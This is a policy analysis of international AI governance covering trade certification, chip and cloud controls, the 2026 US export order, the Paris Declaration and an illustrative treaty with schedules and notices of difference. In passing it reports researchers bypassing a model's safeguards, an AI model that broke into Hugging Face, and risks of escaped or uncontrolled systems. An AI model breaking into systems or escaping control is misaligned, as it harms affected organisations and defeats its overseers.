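Companies complain about the number of rules. Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's charitable arm funded, cite collections of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and 1,400 standards. They describe firms that do not know which rules to follow or which auditors to hire.

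Canada has this problem within its own borders. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, counts five sets of rules for an organisation that operates nationally, and reports that assessing each separately takes 12 to 16 weeks and produces three to five unconnected sets of documents. Etemad's company sells help with compliance, and the paper gives no data to support the estimate. Its proposal is still sensible. A company would list all the requirements, find where they overlap and keep one set of evidence for all of them. This would reduce paperwork without requiring Quebec to give up its stricter rules on automated decisions. Governments could help by agreeing on common forms and definitions.

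Fragmentation is harder on small countries, which have fewer officials to write rules or attend meetings. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that scattered institutions force governments to spread their money and staff thinly, which shuts out the poorer ones. They also warn that a single institution takes longer to set up and can lock in errors. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and countries took almost three decades to agree on a correction.

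A small country can borrow some of its rules from others. Since 2024 Britain's medicines regulator has been able to rely on assessments by other regulators, such as those of the United States, the EU and Japan, while keeping the final decision. Iceland or Rwanda could do the same for medical AI. Unlike under a binding common rule, the country could stop relying on another regulator when that regulator makes a mistake.

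### The argument from human rights

Some people think rules on bias and privacy should not vary by country at all. They hold that everyone has a right to equal treatment and a private life, whether or not a violation affects people abroad. Because this argument rests on values, evidence about spillovers cannot refute it. Bengio and colleagues covered bias and privacy in their 2025 assessment but left them out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier, and they pointed to a UN scientific panel for the wider concerns.

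The argument shows a weakness in deciding which rules can vary by whether the harm crosses borders. Leaving rules on discrimination to each country assumes that its courts and voters can correct it. A minority that its own government tracks with ethnicity-recognition cameras has no such remedy, so letting the rules vary leaves its members unprotected.

International agreements have had little effect on these rules so far. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to implement it at the time of writing. The Council of Europe has gone further with a binding convention on AI and human rights, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed in September 2024, but it lets each party choose how to deal with private companies.

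Unlike a ban on publishing dangerous weights, a human-rights treaty protects the residents of any country that joins and keeps its promises, even if its neighbours refuse, so willing governments can start without waiting for the others. But it is also much easier for a government to sign such a treaty and change nothing, because the people harmed by the breach can't vote in the countries that could object.

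## Countries that stay outside an agreement

An agreement on weakest-link requirements can survive a country's refusal to join if that country lacks the means to cause the harm, or would lose more than it gained by staying out. Members can help bring about both conditions by refusing to trade with countries outside the agreement, withholding chips and computing services from them, making their own companies follow the rules abroad, and paying for regulators in poorer countries that cannot afford them.

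### Refusing to trade with uncertified countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a detailed scheme based on trade. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards and write them into national law. In one version, a country would license training runs above 10^24 operations (a hundredth of California's threshold), the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
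2. The organization checks each country's laws, and whether its regulator can enforce them.
3. Members ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting chips and models to those countries.
4. As an optional extra, a country keeps its certificate only if it imposes these bans itself.

Sanctions are often weak because a member that punishes an outsider loses some trade, so each member would prefer the others to do it. The optional step addresses this by taking away the certificate of any member that keeps trading with outsiders. To keep its certificate, a member has to enforce the bans or persuade everyone to change the rule. Trager and colleagues warn that the arrangement could break down if a large market left, because other members might then drop their bans too.

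Banning AI trade with outsiders becomes more effective as more countries join the agreement. Suppose a country gains 3 units a year by ignoring the standards, and its AI trade with each member is worth 0.5 units a year. If five members refuse to trade with it, it loses 2.5 and stays out. If seven refuse, it loses 3.5 and is better off joining, after which a similar outsider would lose 4. The hard part is therefore recruiting the first few large markets. A country with a huge home market and little AI trade with members may never lose enough to make joining worthwhile.

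Financial regulators have used a similar method for decades. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. It cannot fine anyone, but banks elsewhere examine business with listed countries more closely. In 2021 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduces foreign capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the Task Force's 40 recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. They note that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess, so better laws may not have reduced the crime much.

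The grey list works less well on powerful countries. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade on preventing companies from hiding their real owners, but the Task Force never grey-listed it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows which goods a trade ban can cover. Members banned imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and then imports of refrigerators and other products containing them. They also considered banning imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they concluded this was not feasible.

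An import ban on anything whose supply chain includes uncertified AI would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up on a ban of this kind. Members of an AI agreement could more realistically refuse to let uncertified AI services operate in their markets and stop their own governments from buying them.

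Market access can therefore support rules on testing, safeguards and incident reports for developers that need foreign customers. It has less effect on developers that give their weights away, because they have no sales to lose. Certifying countries helps a little, since one company's reckless release could shut every AI exporter in its country out of foreign markets, and those exporters would press their government to prevent such releases.

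### Withholding chips and computing power

If a country outside the agreement cannot get enough advanced chips, it cannot train a dangerous model, even if its laws allow it. A few companies control the supply. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the specialized memory that AI chips need. A handful of governments could therefore cut off a buyer, as long as none of them allows sales that the others block. Existing export-control groups for weapons technology have a "no undercut" policy to prevent this.

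Withholding chips from outsiders mostly delays them. An outsider with 1,000 smuggled chips of a recent type would need more than three years for a training run of 10^26 operations. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about four months.

China is the hardest case because it makes its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The two estimates for 2025 differ somewhat, but either supply would be small by American standards and big enough for several very large training runs. The Center for a New American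 Security, a think tank, estimated that another 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

Chip controls limit how many large models China can train and how many customers it can serve, but they do not stop it from training large models. Chinese open models trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, and there is no good way to tell whether that gap would be different without the controls. The controls also depend on politics in the supplying country. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which the US had previously withheld, to approved Chinese customers.

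A country outside the agreement that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. For the members, renting is safer than selling, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time but a seller can't take back a chip. Under the scheme Trager and colleagues describe, licensed data centres would refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. American law is unclear on whether the government can control remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that a bill to let it control such access was still before Congress in June.

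A customer could also hide a big training run by splitting it among several providers. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report in *Access is Not Safety* that the methods for training one model across data centres in different countries have matured rapidly since 2023, though nobody has shown that the newest ones work at the scale of the largest models. If they do work at that scale, providers will have to compare customer records to spot a split run.

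Controlling chips and cloud services protects limits on AI development from being undermined by countries outside the agreement. It also indirectly protects rules on publishing weights, because an outsider can't publish a model it couldn't train. These controls do little once a dangerous model is public, and they do nothing about DNA suppliers that fail to screen orders.

### Holding companies to the rules abroad

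Under reciprocity in banking, a bank's home regulator enforces the capital buffer requirements of the countries where the bank lends. Members of an AI agreement could go further and apply the common standard to their companies even in countries that have no such standard. If Canada were a member, a Canadian developer that moved its testing to a data centre in a non-member country would still have to meet the standard, and Canada would enforce it.

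Rich countries already treat bribery this way. Under a 1997 treaty, each member punishes its own companies for bribing foreign officials, whether or not the officials' country has joined. In 2008 the German company Siemens paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities over bribes in countries including Argentina and Bangladesh.

Reciprocity suits rules on testing, safeguards for hosted models, the security of weights stored abroad and notices to victims of an incident. It removes most of the advantage of moving to a lax country, but it does not affect the outside country's own developers. If those developers win business as a result, companies in member countries will ask their governments to relax the rules. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage.

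### Helping countries that cannot comply

Some countries would accept an agreement's standards but stay outside because they cannot meet them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organization could inspect companies for any government that asks, while that government keeps the power to punish the companies. A small country would save the cost of building a technical agency and keeping it up to date. Aviation has a precedent for helping countries meet shared standards. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, it sent its own staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to help fix the problems. France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated training courses.

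Money also helped bring every country into the Montreal Protocol. The threat of a trade ban alone had not persuaded China and India, the two most populous countries, to join. They stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch to safer chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The resulting fund has approved more than $4 billion for projects in developing countries, which also had an extra ten years to meet the main limits. Every UN member had joined by 2009. The trade ban and the fund worked together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

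Help works best where a country mainly lacks staff, for example to screen DNA orders or to protect model weights in the foreign data centres it hosts. It does not persuade a government that wants to publish dangerous models to stop. It also works badly for countries with frontier developers, because foreign inspectors could learn trade secrets, so Trager and colleagues expect these countries to supervise their own companies.

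### The American export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce.

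The order showed that a government can cut off foreign users of a hosted model within hours, and that such a step has little basis in law. The department used a private letter to one company, a method it normally uses to stop chips from reaching particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the letter's breadth unprecedented. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

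The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was small, but if its tests were sound, the order denied foreign users an ability they could get from a Chinese developer. An export control on a model, like a rule on securing its weights, is useful only until someone outside the controls offers an equivalent.

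The order also hurt allies. On 2 June Anthropic had opened its programme for defenders to European organizations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and ten days later they lost access. President Macron of France called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concluded that Europe's best cyber defences depend on permission that a foreign government can revoke at will. They want mid-sized countries to pool their computing power and build frontier models together.

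That plan would give these countries more say over how developers train and control models, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey intend, but it would also increase the number of places that could break a limit. An agreement could reduce the demand for new frontier developers by promising members that nobody will withdraw their access without notice and a stated reason. That promise would also give outsiders a reason to join.

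### The supply-chain accord of November 2026

On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025 to secure the supplies needed for advanced AI. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the ten countries proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, but did not settle how to carry out their commitments. The State Department has proposed spending up to $50 million on a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, although the public funding listing showed a total of $0.

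The accord does not yet keep dangerous technology from outsiders. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out that it contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports. The ten signatories also did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies have the most control over chipmaking. The site cited a *Financial Times* report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. But Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) described EU countries' worries about vague definitions and losing their freedom to regulate.

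The accord also differs in that it deals with who can get chips, minerals and machines, not with how members' own companies test or secure their models. A member could comply fully and still let a local developer publish a dangerous model. If members later made access to the supply chain conditional on safety standards, the accord would be much more like the certification scheme.

### Objections to exclusion

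The most serious objection is that excluded countries learn to do without the members. A country that has built its own chips, models and customers has little to lose by staying out. China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before the United States restricted sales of AI chips in 2022, but the restrictions gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. A threat to withhold chips therefore loses force each time a government carries it out, and it works better if the outsider knows exactly what would restore the supply. The Montreal Protocol, for example, allowed trade with a country that had not joined if the country could show that it was meeting the limits anyway.

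Outsiders also suspect that safety is a cover for commercial advantage. China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by criticising closed and exclusive groups. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. China has a commercial interest in saying so, but the suspicion is reasonable when the country that sets the conditions also has the leading companies.

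Two World Trade Organization rulings show how to distinguish trade restrictions that serve a protective purpose from protectionism. In 1998 its judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, because the United States had demanded essentially its own method and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. The United States then agreed to accept any programme that protected turtles as well as its own did, and offered talks to the countries that had complained. In 2001 the judges upheld the revised ban. If countries in an AI agreement wanted their restrictions on outsiders to survive the same scrutiny, they would judge other countries by results and apply their tests to themselves first.

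The third objection is that exclusion hurts the countries that most need help. A country with a GDP of $20 billion would, on average, lose about $1.5 billion in foreign capital if it were grey-listed, far more than it would cost to hire competent regulators. No African or Latin American country signed the San Francisco Declaration. Members can avoid much of this harm by restricting trade only where an outsider could break a requirement. Denying Malawi chips to enforce a rule on publishing frontier weights would achieve nothing, because Malawi has no frontier weights. If a company in Malawi sold unscreened DNA, members would have a reason to act, but they should offer help first.

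### American-led and UN-wide bodies

In July 2026 Sam Altman proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). At the G7 summit in June, Amodei had reportedly argued for an American-led coalition that would share frontier models and limit trade in chips in ways that excluded China. In September, the leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models instead asked all UN members to explore a new institution.

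| Proposal | Who could join | What members would get | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Countries and companies that follow its rules | Access to the technology | No access |
| Amodei's coalition, as reported | Countries aligned with the United States | Structured access to frontier models | Limits on chips for China |
| Trager and colleagues' organization | Any country that passes its checks | Free trade in AI products | Import bans, and possibly chip bans |
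| The institution in the Call for Control | All UN members | Common standards, verification and emergency meetings | Aims to have none |

A small club can start quickly, and an American-led one would control much of what outsiders want. Its members would also trust one another with sensitive test results. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists criticisms that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. A UN-wide body would have more authority with countries that have no AI industry, and it could include China. But it would be slow, and the American government has rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

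Rules on publishing weights or limiting development still depend mainly on the United States and China. A club that leaves China out can stop a third country from catching up, but it can do little about the developers who publish the strongest open models. Altman cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and the Soviet Union was a founding member of that agency in 1957. The agency reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest the same for AI.

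They also think a club and a global body could coexist, with a few standards for everyone and stricter ones among allies. The American and Chinese governments could then agree on a narrow rule, such as a ban on publishing models that help people make biological weapons, while each worked with its own allies on everything else.

In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in about a month without the Soviet Union, which did not join until 1970. The others could tolerate its absence for 26 years because they could refuse Soviet aircraft permission to land.

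## An agreement that combines the designs

Members of an AI agreement could refuse an outsider's hosted service, much as some countries once refused Soviet aircraft, but they could not keep out a file that people copy privately. A single rule on departures therefore cannot suit every requirement. The agreement could sort its requirements into schedules, or annexes, each with its own rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly divides the chemicals it controls into three schedules, with the tightest limits on those that have almost no peaceful use.

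The four schedules below apply this idea to AI. They are an illustration, and no government has proposed them.

### What goes where

Fixed rules apply in the same form in every member country, as ICAO's rules of the air do over the high seas. Minimum standards work like the Basel capital ratios, which countries may exceed but not go below. Shared methods cover testing, reporting and labelling, and a country may depart from one if it files a notice of the difference. The agreement does not cover national matters, and countries need not report how they handle them.

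| Schedule | Requirement | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No publication of model weights above an agreed danger level | Nobody can block or recall the copies |
| Fixed rules | No publication of tools designed to make child sexual abuse images | Copies spread, and victims can live anywhere |
| Fixed rules | One definition of an incident and one severity scale | Otherwise an alert means different things to sender and receiver |
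| Fixed rules | A cap on training compute, once every country near the frontier joins | One country racing ahead would end the others' restraint |
| Minimum standards | Protection of weights against theft | Thieves choose the weakest site, but countries can reach the same level by different means |
| Minimum standards | Safeguards on hosted models | Attackers choose the laxest service, but its provider can correct it |
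| Minimum standards | Screening of DNA orders | Buyers choose the supplier that does not screen |
| Minimum standards | Testing before release, and a halt if the developer cannot show control | An escaped system could harm any country, and extra caution harms none |
| Minimum standards | An alert within 24 hours for the gravest incidents | Other countries lose the time that the sender wastes |
| Shared methods | Test protocols and report formats | Others can allow for a departure they know about |
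| Shared methods | Deadlines for ordinary incident reports | Other sources make up part of the delay |
| Shared methods | Logs of how AI helps to design new models | Outsiders cannot yet verify a stricter limit |
| Shared methods | Machine-readable marks on AI content, and disclosure of content rules trained into exported models | Users abroad need the information, not the same rule |
| National matters | Hiring, credit, cars and medical devices | The harm is mostly local, and regulators can stop it |
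| National matters | Privacy, liability, political content and visible labels | The duties can follow the user, and countries want different things |
| National matters | Penalties, and the choice between a licence and a notice | Other countries need the result, not the punishment |

A country may ban more than a fixed rule requires, but it may not change the test, the danger level or the definitions. If Canada banned all open-weight models, Canadians could still download foreign ones, so the stricter ban would not protect anyone else. Setting a different danger level would do more harm, because other countries could no longer rely on Canada's certificates.

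Several placements are debatable. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face would probably object to any fixed rule on weights, and people who see equal treatment as a universal right would move hiring and privacy into the minimum standards. The Trump administration has accepted no cap on development. The halt for uncontrolled models has more stated support than its place on the list might suggest. According to Xinhua, Sam Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

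### How a country files a difference

A country filing a notice of difference would set the common text beside its national rule and state whether its rule is looser, stricter or different in some other way. It would give the reason, list the developers and services affected, propose an end date, and name an official whom other governments can call. Countries would have to file the notice before the national rule takes effect, which is earlier than Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires.

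| Step | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | 90 days before the national rule starts, or 3 days after an emergency tightening | The country sends the notice to a small secretariat |
| Publication | 5 days after filing | The secretariat publishes it, but shows details useful to attackers only to members |
| Comments | 30 days after publication | Governments, companies and researchers can respond |
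| Review | 60 days after publication | Three experts from other countries grade the effect abroad |
| Expiry | 2 years for looser rules | The common method applies again unless the country files a new notice with current evidence |

Each year, every member would also confirm that it complies with each standard or has filed a difference. The public register would mark any missing confirmation as "not confirmed", and other members could then refuse certificates from the country that left it out. This would correct the weakness in aviation, where a government that never replies appears to comply.

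The reviewers would ask whether the difference could cause harm abroad that nobody could block or reverse. They would then grade its effect on other countries as none, limited, significant or severe, much as Basel reviewers do. The country could keep the difference only if they graded the effect as none or limited.

Reviewers can give the same difference different grades in different countries. A three-week delay in ordinary incident reports would matter far more from the United States than from Kenya, which has no frontier developer. Governments may call this unequal treatment, but the reviewers are supposed to measure the effect on others.

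A grade would stand unless two-thirds of the other members rejected it, so a country could not veto its own review. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a stronger version of this rule, under which members adopt a panel's ruling unless they all agree to reject it. The AI agreement would also need a standing list of reviewers and a rule for drawing names by lot, so that no country could stop reviews by blocking appointments. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges.

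### Four notices from one country

Suppose a fictional member, Tarvia, has one frontier developer, which is six months behind the leaders and releases its model weights for free. Tarvia files four notices on the same day.

| Notice | Who reviews it | Result | What other countries may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers get 30 days to report any incident, instead of the common 10 | Three foreign experts | Accepted for ordinary incidents for two years, refused for the gravest | Require faster reports from Tarvian companies that sell to them |
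| Frontier models need a licence before they go on sale | Secretariat, and experts only if someone complains | Recorded as stricter than the minimum | Ask for a review if Tarvia favours its own developer |
| The developer may publish dangerous weights without testing | All members, in an emergency meeting | Refused | Offer to test the model, then restrict chips, cloud services and sales |
| AI services must follow Tarvia's political-content rules | Nobody | Returned as unnecessary | Ask what rules an exported model contains, or choose another model |

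The reporting notice covers two requirements and fails on one of them. If a developer confirms an ordinary incident on 1 March, Tarvia's rule delays the report from 11 March to 31 March. The experts grade the effect of this delay as limited, since Tarvia has only one developer and victims often notice an attack themselves. But for an attack that is still spreading, Tarvia must keep the 24-hour alert, which is a minimum standard.

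Tarvia's licence is lawful even if foreign developers dislike it. They can complain if the regulator makes them repeat tests an accredited laboratory has already run, or if it approves the local company without proper checks. The WTO's shrimp rulings depended on similar questions. Other members can also help Tarvia check developers' evidence. If a Californian developer applies for a licence, officials in California could check its evidence on Tarvia's behalf, much as bank regulators enforce one another's capital buffers.

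The notice about weights matters most. The secretariat would tell every member within a day, and testing institutes would offer to examine the model. British and American testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due out, so a quick check is possible, though a thorough one takes longer. If the model scored below the danger level, Tarvia could let the company publish the weights. If it scored above, or Tarvia refused the test, members could stop supplying chips and computing power, bar the developer's paid services and stop sharing sensitive results with Tarvia. They would also warn software makers and hospitals.

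None of these measures would bring the weights back if the company published them anyway. Tarvia might not have filed, since a government planning such a release has little reason to announce it. Members would therefore need to watch developers directly rather than rely on the register. The refusal still helps people inside Tarvia who oppose the release, and it leaves no basis for claiming that the agreement permitted the release.

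The political-content rules need no approval, because they apply to services inside Tarvia. If the developer trained them into a model that people download abroad, the developer would have to say so under the shared disclosure method. Foreign governments could refuse to buy the model for schools, but they could not ask Tarvia to change its law.

### Moving a requirement between schedules

Which requirements should be the same everywhere will change as models change. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* argues that AI safety lacks the scientific maturity of industries with settled thresholds, and recommends that governments adopt interim thresholds and keep updating them. An agreement could do the same for whole requirements, by provisionally deciding which ones must be the same everywhere and updating that list.

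Any member or testing institute could propose a move up or down. If institutes in two countries had reproduced the evidence for a move up, members would have 30 days to object. The stricter rule would then apply for a year and lapse unless two-thirds of members confirmed it. A move down would need the same vote before it took effect. For fixed rules, an objection from any capable country would stop the interim move, because a publication rule that left out China or the United States, for example, would burden the other countries without protecting them.

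Suppose the agreement at first only requires members to test models for help with making contagious pathogens. On 1 March, British and Japanese institutes both find that a newly released closed model helps novices enough to pass the agreed danger level, and a scientific panel confirms the finding by 15 March. A fixed rule against publishing such models could start on 14 April. If the best open-weight developer is six months behind, the rule would take effect four and a half months before that developer could publish an equally dangerous model.

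A requirement can also lose its purpose. If someone outside the agreement published an open model that matched a protected model in some ability, the agreement could relax the security standard for that ability, as the EU's Code of Practice already does. This decision would need care, because a developer's newest model usually has other abilities that no open model matches.

The Montreal Protocol offers a precedent for quick changes. If consensus fails, its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals already on its lists, and the new limits bind all members about six months later without fresh ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment, which each country must ratify. An AI agreement could similarly let members adjust thresholds by vote but require a ratified amendment to add a subject.

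### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration is the closest thing to such an agreement that governments have signed, but it is not binding. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks on 9 November 2026. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, according to Stanciuc.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands published a list the next day that added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, but only the Canadian list includes the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The Canadian list also has four civil-society groups, among them Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and Henry Papadatos's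 SaferAI. Others can still join the declaration.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

Signatories made three commitments:

1. **Evaluation.** They will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. It will focus on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.
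2. **Responsibility.** They will ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluators checking. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting models down.
3. **Information.** They will share information and early warnings about serious incidents, and they see value in classifying incidents the same way. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

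The shutdown promise is broader than most current laws because it covers training and internal use, so it would have applied to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. But it covers only operations the developer controls, which excludes every downloaded copy. Governments also recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but did not say how to do so.

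The commitment on responsibility leaves the content of safety standards to each country, so a signatory with weak standards can keep its promise by enforcing them. In the four-schedule design, almost everything in the declaration would be a shared method. The declaration contains no common minimum and no fixed rule, since developers only acknowledge the risk of stripped safeguards. Signatories committed to sharing information and early warnings about incidents, but they set no deadline or severity scale and left open whether to create a cooperation mechanism. Nichols (2026) adds in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that nobody has explained how signatories will enforce the commitments.

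Signatories have no procedure for reporting departures from the common framework. If Norway adopted the standard format for test results and Bahrain used its own, readers of the shared repository would have to discover the difference themselves.

### Amodei's proposals and the UN dialogue

Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei told members that "no company and no nation can manage this alone" (Reuters, *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*, 2026). He proposed cooperation in three areas: narrow agreements that every country can support, systems that let states assess frontier models and verify commitments, and global testing standards and notices of serious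 incidents.

His example of a narrow agreement, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, resembles a fixed rule. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, had already dismissed calls for an agreement on the subject as "disconnected from reality". The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop such weapons with any tool, so a new promise by governments not to use AI would add little. An agreement would add more if it obliged governments to regulate the models themselves, for example by requiring companies to test them before publishing their weights. Officials can check such tests more easily than the work of a secret laboratory.

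Most existing proposals lack verification systems like Amodei's, and the fixed rules depend on such systems. He did not say who would do the checks or what would happen to a country that failed them.

The UN's own process is broader and slower. Delegates from 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and the next round is due in May 2027. The Dialogue's co-leads for safety, Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, set out their own recommendations in September. They want independent tests against agreed thresholds before release, published safety protocols, and monitoring of incidents (Finlay, 2026, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*). Under their proposal, the UN would draw up a common baseline from existing texts, such as the OECD's AI principles and the safety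 commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and countries would decide what to add to it.

That is close to a schedule of minimum standards, but a baseline assembled from voluntary texts would be as vague as they are. The co-leads also propose a fund to pay for poorer countries' participation, like the one for the UN's climate science panel, and small cross-border trials to test whether different regulatory systems can work together. These trials could show which differences matter before anyone has to classify them.

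| Proposal | What it would make common | What it leaves open | Process for declaring differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration | Evaluation framework, format for results, early warnings of incidents | Safety standards, risk limits, dates and enforcement | None |
| Amodei's three areas | Narrow bans, tests, verification and incident notices | Who verifies, and what follows a breach | None |
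| Finlay and Bogantes Zamora's recommendations | A safety baseline and testing before release | The thresholds and their enforcement | None, though trials would compare systems |
| Council of Europe convention | Principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Most private companies and national security | Partial |

The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to a system of filed differences. Each party must declare how it will apply the convention's aims to private companies, and can amend the declaration later. No outside expert assesses these declarations, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private activity and national security to limit the treaty's effect. Public declarations achieve little unless the treaty also sets minimum requirements.

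### Objections to the design

A filing system can let countries avoid a rule legally. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling, but its treaty exempts any member that objects within 90 days. Norway objected, so it broke no rule when it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. An AI agreement that let countries opt out of the rule on dangerous weights this way would be worse than having no agreement, because it would reassure people without protecting them.

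For this reason the illustrative agreement accepts looser national rules only for shared methods, and gives them an end date. A government could still renew a slow reporting deadline every two years with a slightly different excuse. Refusing all differences would probably be worse, because the same government would then report late without saying so, and other countries would wrongly believe that they were up to date. A country that leaves an entry blank loses recognition, so that governments have more to lose by staying silent than by filing a difference.

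Governments would also dispute which schedule each requirement belongs in. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* records that members already disagreed in September 2025 about whether to centralise AI governance or leave it to national frameworks. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), a year later the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared global governance. China's support might not last once negotiators reached the rule on publishing weights, which would affect Chinese developers most.

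If requirements are sorted separately, a dispute over one is less likely to block the others. The two governments could agree on the severity scale for incidents and leave the compute cap for later, whereas a single treaty text would tie them together. Negotiators could also start a disputed requirement in a looser schedule and write down in advance what evidence would move it up. But the objection has force for the fixed rules, because the countries whose consent matters are the ones with the most to lose. The first version of the fixed schedule might contain only the incident definitions and a publication rule for biological abilities.

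Diplomacy is slow. The Stimson Center, a think tank, observed after the 2025 debate that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took until November 2019 to agree to add Novichok agents to its strictest schedule of controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. At that pace, a rule on a newly discovered AI ability would take effect almost two years after open models had gained the same ability.

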